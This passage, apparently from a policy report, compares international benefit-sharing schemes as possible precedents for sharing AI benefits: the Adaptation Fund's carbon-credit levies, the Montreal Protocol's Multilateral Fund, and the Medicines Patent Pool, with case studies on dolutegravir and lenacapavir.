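Donors made the 2026 pledges at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November. Spain promised $27.8 million, more than half of the total, and Germany $11.1 million. Ireland, Belgium, Portugal and Estonia pledged the rest. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing.

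Germany had pledged about $69 million a year earlier, half of that year's total, so its cut alone accounts for two-thirds of the drop. The number of contributors fell from 17 in 2022 to 11 in 2025 and six in 2026. Governments can stop contributing without breaking any rule because the Fund, unlike the Montreal Protocol's fund, cannot bill its donors.

Demand has grown. In 2025 the board doubled the maximum funding for any one country to $40 million. Power Shift Africa's *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund*, an article from a Kenyan think tank that campaigns for more climate finance, puts requests at $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion and the money available at $455 million. The available money would be enough to give eleven countries the new maximum.

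### The levies under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced the CDM with a new UN-run credit market under its Article 6.4, which gives the Fund a larger share. The Fund receives 5% of the credits from each issue, plus 3% of the fee that developers pay when the UN issues them. Some old Kyoto credits can also move into the new system. A project that earns 100,000 credits would now give the Fund 5,000, worth €40,000 at only €8 each. An exemption for the poorest host countries, like the one under Kyoto, would cost the Fund little, because those countries have hosted few projects.

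The new levy had raised nothing by late November 2026 because the trustee had not sold any of the Fund's share of credits, the first of which the mechanism's supervisors approved in March. Jain (2026), in *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline as backlog and methodology rollout weigh*, describes a shrinking list of projects under the Paris mechanism. Host governments have a reason to be cautious that they did not have under Kyoto, because nearly every country now has its own target. If a government lets another country count a tonne towards that country's target, it must add the tonne back to its own emissions.

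Governments also took years to make the Fund legally ready for the money. It had to move from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, and the World Bank needed new terms as trustee. The Kyoto rules divided board seats partly by a fixed list of industrialised countries drawn up in the 1990s, while the Paris Agreement refers to "developed" and "developing" countries without listing them. The parties disagreed about which terms to use for the board, and their November 2025 conference ended without a decision. *Putting pledges into practice*, from the London research institute IIED, blames the dispute for keeping much-needed money from the Fund. This claim seems overstated for the period the paper covers, because there were no credits to sell until the following March.

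COP31 settled the matter with a 17-member board on which developing countries will hold 10 or 11 seats. Sustainability Online's *Adaptation Fund announces new finance from carbon markets* (2026) quotes the board's chair, Ali Daud Mohamed: "As the carbon markets grow, support for adaptation will grow." The Fund's history since 2012 shows that support can also shrink when the markets do.

Much of the growth in carbon trading may happen where the levy doesn't apply. Under Article 6.2, two governments can trade emission cuts directly. Switzerland, for example, has an agreement to buy them from Ghana. At the 2021 conference in Glasgow, developing countries asked for a compulsory levy on these trades too, but the United States and the EU opposed it. The final text strongly encourages contributions but doesn't require them. A compulsory levy would also have been harder to collect, because governments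 can record these trades in their own registries and no central office issues the credits.

Suppose a developer in Ghana has a million credits that would sell for $20 each. Under Article 6.4, the Fund would take 50,000 of them, worth $1 million, and the developer would have to sell the rest at $21.05 each to earn as much as it could from a direct trade, which has no levy. Some buyers may pay that for the UN's approval. Others will trade directly, and the Fund will lose its 5% on each of those trades.

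Forecasts of the Fund's income from the new market range from tens of millions of dollars to several billion. At $20 a credit, the UN would have to issue 300 million credits a year for the 5% share to meet the Fund's $300 million annual target. The CDM issued about that many in its busiest years.

The EU could again be the most important buyer, because it plans to count some international credits towards its 2040 climate target. In a 2025 policy brief, Schneider and colleagues at the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, suggest that the EU use only credits that give the Fund a larger share, such as 10%. On 100 million credits at $20 each, the Fund would then receive $200 million instead of $100 million. The EU will decide how many credits its members may use, and it can lower that number later without consulting the Fund.

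## The Montreal Protocol: paying poorer countries to switch technology

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1990 it has had a fund that bills rich members and pays poorer ones to stop using those chemicals, whereas the Adaptation Fund has to ask its donors for money every year. Every UN member state has joined the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

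### The threat from future factories

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable and non-toxic, and manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases drift into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that breaks down ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed that rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They later replaced that target with a complete phase-out by 1996.

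Rich countries then used 88% of the world's CFCs, but that share was likely to fall. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) cites a forecast that India and China alone would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). If both countries kept expanding production, rich countries could give up CFCs completely and still lose much of the ozone layer.

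The CFC makers were the companies best placed to develop substitutes, but they did not yet have good ones in 1987. DuPont, the leading American producer, had stopped most of its research around 1980 and restarted it in 1986, when an international agreement looked likely. By 1988 it was offering competitively priced replacements for some uses, but many other substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. DuPont supported international limits because it expected strict American rules anyway, and a worldwide phase-out would bind its competitors and create customers for its new products.

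### What China and India held out for

The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and let them use up to 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person a year in the meantime. For China, with 1.1 billion people, that allowed 330,000 tonnes, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s. The text also promised help but gave no details. Before the London negotiations, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world to have joined.

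China and India argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay the full cost of solving it. China proposed a global fund and wanted substitutes free of charge. Indian officials also worried about "green imperialism". If India closed its CFC factories and could not make the replacements, it would depend on foreign companies for a basic industrial chemical. The United States at first opposed a fund because it feared setting a precedent for other environmental problems.

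Governments created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990 to help poorer countries pay for the switch. The amended protocol describes the money needed as "predictable" and states that the arrangement does not prejudge how governments handle other environmental issues. Members set the budget at $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

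The extra $80 million is a rough measure of the bargaining power the two countries gained by holding out, which came almost entirely from CFCs they might make in the future. A small country such as Togo could not have forced rich governments to create a fund by refusing to sign. But the Fund was open to every developing member whose consumption was below the 0.3 kg limit, so small countries benefited from the bargaining power of large ones.

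### How the Fund pays

Every three years an expert panel estimates what developing countries will need, and the members then agree on a budget. Under Article 10, developed members contribute in proportion to their assessed shares of the UN budget. They may provide part of their contribution as direct aid to a particular country if that aid meets the Fund's rules.

The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching. Suppose a refrigerator factory in Thailand spends $1 million on equipment that works without CFCs and saves $200,000 because the new process wastes less. The incremental cost is $800,000. If the owner also doubles the factory's size, the owner pays for the expansion. Eligible costs include patents and royalties as well as machines.

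The word "agreed" lets the Fund control spending, and it has caused arguments. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*, an Indian account from 1997, puts the net cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion, while the Fund had approved about $24 million for the country in four years. India's estimate probably included costs that the Fund would never have accepted, but *The phase continues*, a 1995 report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, shows that Indian officials had expected far more money.

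The Executive Committee, a board of seven developed and seven developing countries, approves the projects. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other. The board has refused bad proposals from the start. At its third meeting, it rejected every work programme from the agencies that carry out projects, such as the World Bank, because the programmes overlapped and were confusing.

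Recipients also have some protection if donors fail to pay. Article 5(5) says that developing members' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial cooperation and technology transfer.

The next two paragraphs of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* let a country notify the Secretariat if it has done everything practicable and still can't comply because the money or technology fell short. Members must then decide at their next meeting what to do, and until they decide, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country. Malaysia used the same logic informally in 1999, when it said it would delay its CFC phase-out unless more funding arrived. Poorer countries have no comparable leverage over the Cali Fund's companies or the Adaptation Fund's donors.

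Generous terms also encouraged abuse. Developing countries' limits on the main CFCs depended on their average use in 1995–97, so a country that used more in those years could use more later. In 1996 China asked the Fund for money to convert one factory making halons, ozone-destroying gases used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The Fund's board then required countries to show that their total use of a chemical would fall, and it ruled out paying to convert or close any plant built after August 1995.

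### Closing the market to outsiders

The Fund made joining cheaper, and trade restrictions gave countries another reason to join. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could prove they were meeting the Protocol's limits anyway were exempt.

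Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators, and switching to safer chemicals would cost it $30 million a year. If treaty members buy a fifth of its exports, staying out costs it $20 million in lost sales, so it is better off outside. If they buy half, staying out costs it $50 million, so it should join. Each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join. If the Fund covers the $30 million, the country gains by joining even when few others have.

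The ban cost members little, since their chemical companies were leaving the CFC business anyway. Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the trade measures. Some wanted to draw countries into the treaty, while others wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside it.

The ban worked on countries that bought CFCs, but China and India made their own and could have sold them to other countries outside the treaty. DeSombre concludes that the trade rules alone would not have brought China and India into the treaty. Pfluger also considers the money decisive, supported by the threat of sanctions, and notes that Chinese exporters wanted to keep their access to members' markets. The dates don't fully separate the effect of the ban from that of the money, because the import ban began only months before governments created the Fund. But both countries knew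 the ban was coming and still refused to join without money.

### What the money bought

Developed countries had paid in $847 million by early 1999, according to DeSombre, and about $2 billion by 2005, according to *The Montreal Protocol Partnerships 2005*. The total passed $4 billion around 2020. Article 10 sets no penalty for a donor that fails to pay. Russia and other former Soviet states, which the Protocol treats as developed, owed most of the early arrears after their economies collapsed, but the large Western donors generally paid.

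Many factories had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs too, so the Fund now pays some countries to replace them. India again won better terms. It belongs to a small group of developing countries that do not have to freeze their use of HFCs until 2028, four years after the others.

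*The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note from the Ozone Secretariat, reports that HFC production and use fell worldwide in 2024, a year after they began falling in developing countries. The Fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, an average of about $1.9 million per country.

In 2023 members agreed a record budget of $965 million for 2024–26 (Climate Citizen, *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate*, 2024). Meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed only $695 million for 2027–29, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years. New contributions will be $360 million, compared with about $500 million for 2018–20. The expert panel had estimated needs of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion (allAfrica, *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*, 2026), so the budget covers 41%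 to 57% of the estimated need.

The Secretariat considers the package adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates disagreed. Donors can fairly ask why the fund needs more when it still has unspent money equal to a third of its last budget. But projects take years to prepare, and a smaller budget makes it harder for governments to plan the later HFC cuts. A smaller budget also gives recipients a stronger case under Article 5(5) if they miss their targets.

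### The return of CFC-11

Developing countries had to stop producing CFCs by 2010, and officially they did. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, were falling more slowly than they should. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings leak CFC-11, but those leaks could not easily explain a rise, so somebody was probably making it again.

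That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. A year later Matt Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with weather models, to work out where the gas was coming from. They found that emissions from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. The likely motive was price, because CFC-11 was cheap and members were restricting the chemical that foam makers had adopted in its place.

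China's government inspected foam factories, prosecuted some producers and tightened its rules, although it disputed that the illegal production was as large as the measurements implied. Members did not cut off trade with China, which would have been very costly for them. By 2019 annual global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

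This is a good result for the treaty, but it came through publicity, pressure from other governments and Chinese policing. The treaty's heaviest penalty played no visible part. Detection involved some luck, because the stations happened to be downwind. Scientists could not locate the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable stations.

Members have been slow to fill that gap. In July 2026 the Fund's board decided to pilot projects for better atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). But at the Kigali meeting in November, governments could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host new stations, or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, also still did not match.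 The governments encouraged voluntary sharing of measurements and asked for more analysis.

Smuggling was a problem long before 2018. In the 1990s the United States taxed CFCs heavily while factories abroad could still make them legally, and industry estimates suggested that up to 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market. DeSombre thought the smuggling acceptable because the tax that attracted smugglers also pushed large companies to switch quickly.

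### Licences for the new chemicals

India had pushed for a duty to transfer technology, and Article 10A requires each member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that developing countries get the best available substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". The duty falls on governments, which cannot easily order a private company to sell its know-how. (Governments dropped the seabed regime's attempt at compulsion four years later.)

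The clause did little for Indian companies that wanted to make CFC substitutes. The trade scholar Jayashree Watal described one that sought technology for HFC-134a, a leading substitute. The foreign owner quoted $25 million and wanted either majority ownership of a joint venture or limits on exports from India. The Indian company considered the price far too high. Indian producers later developed their own process, which took several years.

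Medicines Law & Policy's *Lessons for a pandemic preparedness treaty from previous successes and failures* describes the Montreal Protocol as a rare success in technology transfer. It cites a 2007 study by Andersen and colleagues, which found that patents had caused few serious problems. Most technologies had more than one supplier, some substitutes were old enough to be off patent, and some companies waived royalties. When patent owners wanted payment, the Protocol's Multilateral Fund usually covered it.

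These accounts are compatible because they concern different buyers. A refrigerator factory needed only to use the new chemicals, and the Fund could buy it the equipment, but a chemical company that wanted to make them was asking a competitor for help. The Protocol therefore spread the use of the technology very well but control over it less well, which is close to what India had feared. Patents could become a bigger obstacle as factories move to the newest refrigerants, which are more likely to be patented.

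### Why rich countries paid

Rich countries that paid into the Fund were buying protection for their own citizens. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Protocol would bring the United States benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the benefits would still have been $1.4 trillion. The United States covered a quarter of the Fund's first budget, or about $20 million a year including the extra money for China and India. Even if the benefit estimates were far too high, the payments would still have been worthwhile for the United States.

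The main limit on the Protocol as a precedent is that the United States gained by acting even if nobody else did, whereas a payer in the ten-country example got back 30 cents on the dollar. Sharing AI profits with Malawi would bring American voters no such gain. Paying other countries to follow common safety rules might, if an accident or misuse abroad could cause serious harm in the United States, so the Protocol is a much better model for that kind of payment.

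Many substitutes were expensive or unavailable when governments signed the Protocol, which weakens the objection that substitutes were cheap. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* credits the Protocol with speeding up innovation, because companies knew that buyers would have to switch. But CFCs had a limited range of uses and only a few companies made them, so governments would struggle to repeat this for a technology that most of the economy uses.

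Donors could also see in advance that the bill was limited, because it covered converting particular factories and would end when the conversions did. DeSombre warned that the same promise would be far more expensive for climate change, and that countries might put off action until somebody paid them for it. Unlike the factory conversions, a permanent claim on AI profits would have no end point.

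The companies that held the technology lost little. Much of the Fund's money bought equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in developed countries, so taxpayers there paid for the conversions and the firms gained customers. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, a regime that took a share of a frontier lab's profits would make the technology's holder pay.

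## Patent pools for medicines

The Montreal Protocol obliged governments to help poorer countries get technology that belonged to private companies, but it did little for the Indian firms that wanted to make CFC substitutes. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the international health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, deals directly with the companies. A drug company lets the pool license its patents to generic manufacturers, which make cheaper versions for a list of poorer countries. By the end of 2025 the manufacturers had supplied more than 62 billion doses. Companies take part voluntarily and choose which drugs and countries to include.

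### How the pool works

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, normally for 20 years, and only in the countries that granted it. Generic makers therefore need a licence, except in countries where the drug company never applied for a patent. In *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* (2019), Burrone, Gotham and colleagues describe patent pools as a way for outsiders to get non-exclusive licences to the intellectual property they need, so several manufacturers can compete to make the same drug.

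1. The pool draws up a list of priority drugs with advice from WHO and other experts, then approaches the companies that own the patents.
2. A company that agrees signs a licence listing the countries where generic makers may sell the drug.
3. The pool invites generic makers to apply and gives sublicences to those that can meet its quality requirements.
4. Each maker develops its own version, gets it approved by regulators or by WHO's quality programme, and competes on price.

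The pool's royalties are low. Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, found that more than 60% of its licences charged no royalty. Under about 30%, generic makers paid the patent owner, typically 5% of net sales. Under the rest, the pool collected the royalty and gave it to community HIV organisations in the country of sale.

### Dolutegravir, from licence to patient

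Dolutegravir suppresses HIV quickly and has milder side effects than earlier drugs. American regulators approved it in 2013. Its owner, ViiV Healthcare, licensed it to the pool in April 2014 and made a separate deal with the Indian company Aurobindo. Two other generic makers, Cipla and Mylan, had signed sublicences by July. They then had to develop their versions and set up production, and did not apply for WHO's quality approval until November 2016. The first shipments left no earlier than spring 2017, three years after the licence.

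Generic makers also needed to know that someone would buy the drug. *Advancing global health access through market shaping* describes a September 2017 deal in which donors, health agencies and manufacturers set a ceiling price of about $75 per person per year, and the American aid agency USAID promised in advance to buy from two of the makers. Unitaid and others paid community groups to speed up adoption.

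By 2023, generic dolutegravir had reached 24 million people in 128 low- and middle-income countries, according to an announcement by ViiV and the pool, published in Pharmaceutical Manufacturer. More than 90% of people on HIV treatment in those countries were taking it. Capital Ethiopia's *Access to innovative HIV treatment* (2024) reports 15 licensed generic makers.

Most of those 24 million people would probably have had some treatment anyway. Burrone and colleagues report that 21.7 million people worldwide were already on HIV drugs in 2017, when the first generic dolutegravir was just arriving. For most patients, the licence meant switching to a better pill.

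### How much the licences changed

The Medicines Patent Pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives two sets of estimates of the pool's health impact from 2010 to 2025. One assumes that patients would otherwise have gone without the drugs. The other models the difference between having and not having the pool's licences.

| | If patients would otherwise have had no drug | Difference made by the licences |
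|---|---|---|
| Years of treatment | 168 million | 6.7 million |
| HIV treatment failures averted | 21 million | 540,000 |
| Deaths averted | 2.2 million | 62,000 |

The right-hand column is the better measure of the pool's effect. Its figures are much smaller, probably because generic makers could have sold many of these drugs anyway, either where no patent existed or through direct deals like Aurobindo's. Even so, 62,000 lives is a large effect for an organisation with fewer than 50 staff. The pool also estimates that its licences have saved buyers $2.6 billion.

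The accuracy of these estimates depends on their assumptions about what would have happened without the pool. *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs* (Juneja, Gupta et al., 2017) projected savings of $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on the pool. It multiplied the number of people with HIV in countries that gained access through a pool licence by the gap between the patent owner's price for poorer countries and the generic price, for as long as the patent lasted. If a country has 100,000 patients and the gap is $200 per patient per year, this method credits the pool with $20 million a year until the patent expires. But if the owner would have licensed the drug directly two years later, the pool's true saving is only $40 million in total.

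A model by Morin and colleagues projects that the dolutegravir licence alone will avert about 152,000 deaths between 2017 and 2032 (range 35,000 to 313,000), according to *TRIPS to Where?*, a review of research on licensing. *Quantifying the health and economic impact of voluntary licensing of HIV medicines* (Morin, Das and colleagues, 2022) extended the model to the pool's other HIV drugs. Pool employees worked on both this model and the savings estimate, which is a reason for caution, although they also knew the licences best.

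Galasso and Schankerman studied companies' actual behavior, following 173 drug products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in licensing when a drug entered the pool for a given country with the change over the same years for drugs and countries outside the pool.

The economists tested whether the pool had picked drugs that generic makers were about to license anyway. They compared drugs that entered the pool with drugs on its 2010 priority list for which negotiations had failed. They also compared countries just above and just below the World Bank's upper-middle-income line, because companies often use that line to decide which countries to include. Both comparisons gave results similar to the main one, so the evidence that the pool caused the rise in licensing is strong.

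The rise in actual sales was much smaller. The economists' estimates are:

| | Outside the pool | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generic maker has a licence | 11% | 84% |
| Chance that a licence leads to a launch | 62% | 12% |
| Chance of a generic launch | 7% | 10% |

The bottom row is the product of the two above it. Outside the pool, a generic maker negotiates for the countries where it plans to sell. A pool sublicence can cover up to 131 countries, so a company that plans to sell in ten of them becomes a licensee in all the countries the sublicence covers. Counting licences therefore exaggerates the pool's effect on patients.

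After a drug entered the pool, its owner became less likely to sell it in the countries covered, while generic makers took years to start selling it there. For about four years, the chance that any company sold the drug in those countries was around five percentage points lower. Later, sales volumes rose and prices fell.

These launch figures probably understate the benefit. The sales data cover only 32 countries, mostly middle-income ones outside sub-Saharan Africa, so they miss many of the places where HIV is most common. Many of the licences were also less than five years old.

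In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (2019), Wang applied the same method to HIV drugs, using data on licences, public purchasing, clinical trials and drug approvals. Adding a drug to the pool for a country raised the generic share of purchases there by about seven percentage points, according to UMass Amherst, Wang's university. This result shows a change in suppliers but doesn't measure how many more people received the drugs. The causal claim depends on the assumption that pooled and unpooled drugs would otherwise have followed the same trend.

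Wang also found a slight increase in follow-on trials and approvals, which suggests that the pool did not discourage research. But companies earn little in the countries the pool covers, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen if they had to share a technology in their main markets.

*TRIPS to Where?* cites a study by Simmons and colleagues in which licences for hepatitis C medicines raised the number of people treated by about 54 for every 1,000 diagnosed. The study combines the pool's licences with companies' direct deals, so it does not show the effect of either alone.

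### Why companies sign

Licensing a drug for poor countries costs a company little. If a drug earns $2 billion a year in rich countries and $10 million in the hundred countries on a pool's list, the licence puts about 0.5% of the drug's sales at risk. Galasso and Schankerman argue that in the smallest markets, negotiating and policing a licence can cost more than the company would earn from it, and that the pool takes over much of that work. Companies may also gain a better reputation. In 2024 the Medicines Patent Pool started a "Value Project" to measure what licences are worth to patent owners, and it now presents the results to drug companies, according to its *Breaking New Ground*.

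Donors also shape the market. The Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the American government buy large quantities of HIV drugs for poorer countries. A patent owner could not sell in this market at American prices, but generic makers can profit at low prices if the orders are large enough. Reliance on donors also makes the arrangement vulnerable to aid cuts, which the pool describes as increasingly severe. Treating 24 million people at $75 each costs $1.8 billion a year.

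Companies also know that a government can override a patent. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, allows compulsory licensing, in which a government authorises somebody else to make a patented product without the owner's consent and pays the owner compensation. In an emergency, the government can do this without first trying to negotiate. *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment* reports that when Malaysia moved to issue a compulsory licence for sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug, its owner Gilead added Malaysia, Thailand, Ukraine and Belarus to its own licence. The other three countries benefited from Malaysia's threat without making one themselves. But a government that issues a compulsory licence risks retaliation from the patent owner's home country, and it still has to find a manufacturer.

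All these reasons except the threat of compulsory licensing weaken as a country gets richer. Brazil and China are profitable markets, and donors buy less medicine for them. In 2018, the upper-middle-income line was an average income of about $4,000 per person. Galasso and Schankerman compared countries within $500 of the line and found that pool licences included 56% of drug-country pairs below it and 18% above it. Incomes on either side are similar, and they found no significant difference in HIV rates or health spending.

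The pool can sometimes widen a licence later. ViiV agreed to a separate dolutegravir licence for some upper-middle-income countries. Citeline's *MPP Celebrates First UMIC Dolutegravir Shipments* reports that the first shipments reached Azerbaijan and Belarus within three months. In 2025 ViiV extended its licence for cabotegravir, a long-acting HIV injection, to private buyers in ten countries, including Egypt, India and Vietnam, where it receives royalties.

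### Know-how and the COVID-19 pool

A competent generic company can usually work out how to make a pill from the patent and published research. Vaccines are harder because much of the method, such as which suppliers to use, how to keep batches consistent and which tests to run, exists only in a company's internal records and its employees' experience. TRIPS protects trade secrets and has no explicit provision for compulsory licences on them, so a government that overrides a vaccine patent may still need years to reproduce the vaccine.

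In May 2020, WHO opened the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool and asked companies and researchers to share patents, data and know-how. Almost no company joined. Early contributions came mainly from public research institutions, such as the Spanish National Research Council. Medigen, a Taiwanese company, licensed its vaccine through the pool in August 2023, three months after WHO declared the global emergency over.

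A rapid test that SD Biosensor of South Korea licensed in January 2024 may prove to be the most useful company contribution. The Medicines Patent Pool is now helping Codix Bio, a Nigerian firm, adopt the technology for malaria and HIV tests.

Pfizer licensed its COVID-19 pill, Paxlovid, to the Medicines Patent Pool, which signed up 35 manufacturers to supply 95 poorer countries, royalty-free while the pandemic lasted. But Pfizer and Moderna both refused to license their mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The pill licence did not affect Pfizer's richest markets or oblige it to train competitors, whereas sharing mRNA know-how would have helped other firms make vaccines against many diseases.

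Even voluntary licensing was slow to deliver medicines. The Medicines Patent Pool lists generic versions of the COVID-19 pills Paxlovid and molnupiravir among the new products it helped to supply between 2023 and 2025, after the worst of the pandemic.

WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool set up a hub in South Africa in 2021 without the vaccine makers' help. There the company Afrigen developed its own mRNA process and taught it to others. By the end of 2025, 13 manufacturers in countries such as Senegal, Indonesia and Argentina had received training. The pool's annual report gives two different figures, three and four, for how many had reproduced the process in their own plants. Most of the partners work with batches of only 100 millilitres. They also need products to sell, because a factory cannot keep skilled staff idle until the next pandemic. A second phase, which began in October 2025,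 aims to find them products and make them self-sufficient by 2030.

Patents add a further problem for mRNA vaccines, because different owners hold the rights to making the mRNA and to the fatty particles that carry it into cells. Suppose a manufacturer needs licences from five owners and each charges 4% of sales. The manufacturer pays 20% in total, and no owner takes into account that its charge raises the price and reduces sales for the other four. A single, lower royalty for the whole bundle can increase sales enough to leave every owner as well off as before. Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) show in an economic model that the benefit to buyers grows more than proportionally with the number of patents and owners. So far the Medicines Patent Pool has mostly licensed separate drugs, where this gain does not arise.

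Governments have more influence over know-how before a vaccine exists. A research grant could require the company to license its patents and train other manufacturers once WHO declares a pandemic. Large companies such as Pfizer would probably turn down money on those terms, but smaller ones that depend on public funding might accept. Moderna, for example, had never brought a product to market before COVID-19.

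### Lenacapavir: a company picks its own licensees

Gilead's lenacapavir prevents almost all HIV infections with two injections a year. Gilead has contributed other HIV drugs to the pool, but it licensed this one itself, as it had done for its hepatitis C drugs. Gilead (2024) announced royalty-free agreements with six generic makers, four in India, one in Egypt and one in Pakistan, covering 120 mainly low- and lower-middle-income countries.

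| | Dolutegravir | Lenacapavir |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the generic makers | The pool, apart from Aurobindo | Gilead |
| Licence | Eight months after US approval | Eight months before US approval |
| Generic makers | 15 | 6 |
| First generic deliveries | More than three years after US approval | 17 months after US approval |
| Generic price per person per year | About $75 | About $40 |

In the United States, lenacapavir for prevention costs $28,218 a year, according to MSF Access (2025), the medicines campaign of Doctors Without Borders. That is about 700 times the expected generic price.

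The first shipment of generic lenacapavir reached Zambia on 25 November 2026. Deliveries to Uganda were due within days and to Zimbabwe in early 2027, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). XOL Africa's *Hetero begins African rollout of generic HIV prevention drug lenacapavir* (2026) reports that the Indian company Hetero is sending the three countries an initial 300,000 vials. A six-month dose takes two vials, so this is enough to protect 75,000 people for a year.

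The main argument for Gilead's route is speed. Gilead signed the licences before regulators had approved the drug, so generic makers could start work early. It also promised to supply the drug at no profit until generic makers could meet demand, first for up to two million people over three years and later for up to three million (Gilead, *Len Global Access Fact Sheet*). This helps fill the gap that Galasso and Schankerman found, in which patent owners withdraw before generic makers arrive. More than 125,000 people in Africa had started on lenacapavir by early November (Cullinan, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*, 2026), but demand still far exceeds Gilead's supply (Unitaid, *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia*, 2026).

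Gilead deserves only part of the credit for the speed, because Unitaid and its partners gave money and technical help to Dr. Reddy's, the Indian company whose generic was the first to win American approval. An early licence could also have gone through the pool, which negotiates over unapproved drugs as well as approved ones.

Critics object mainly to the countries that Gilead's licence excludes. Among them are Brazil, Peru, Argentina and Mexico, which supplied more than half the participants in one of the drug's main trials. aidsmap's *Manufacturer’s plans for equitable access to twice-yearly PrEP under fire* cites an estimate that the excluded middle-income countries had over 200,000 new infections in 2023, or 23% of the world total. *Criticisms of Gilead's Voluntary Licence and Access Arrangements From Leading HIV Organisations* records that UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, called the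 exclusions "deeply worrying". In July 2026, as a global AIDS conference opened in Rio de Janeiro, MSF (2026) demanded a price of no more than $40 a year in all low- and middle-income countries and urged governments to use compulsory licences.

The pool's licences also leave out many upper-middle-income countries, so Gilead might not have offered it a longer list of countries. But the pool would have had a mandate to keep asking for more, as it did with dolutegravir, and could have let any qualified manufacturer apply. Under Gilead's own licences, countries outside the list have to persuade Gilead to add them.

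Gilead's licence also restricts sales more tightly than the pool's licences do. The pool often lets generic makers sell outside the listed countries if they infringe no patent there, while Gilead's licence requires customers to agree not to sell the drug to anyone outside the territory. Some restriction makes sense when the same drug costs 700 times as much in the United States. But critics say the clauses also stop the six makers from supplying an excluded country that has issued a compulsory licence, or one where Gilead has no patent. If so, Brazil could override the patent and still be unable to buy from the companies best prepared to make the drug. It would have to find another manufacturer and wait for it to develop a long-acting injection, and Gilead would have less reason to fear a compulsory licence, the threat that helped Malaysia.

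## Oil wealth: national funds and attempts to share across borders

Citizens of a democracy with oil can vote out the ministers who decide where the oil money goes, and those ministers can take the money from oil companies by law. Brazilians have no such power over Gilead's managers, who left Brazil off the company's list. This difference is probably why the largest sharing schemes are national. Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) puts Norway's oil fund at $2.3 trillion, more than 10,000 times what the Adaptation Fund has raised from its levy on carbon credits. National funds are limited as models for sharing across borders because people abroad have no vote. In Chad and the Timor Sea, governments tried to settle who would benefit from oil through cross-border agreements, and both agreements changed under pressure.

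### Norway: foreign shares, Norwegian owners

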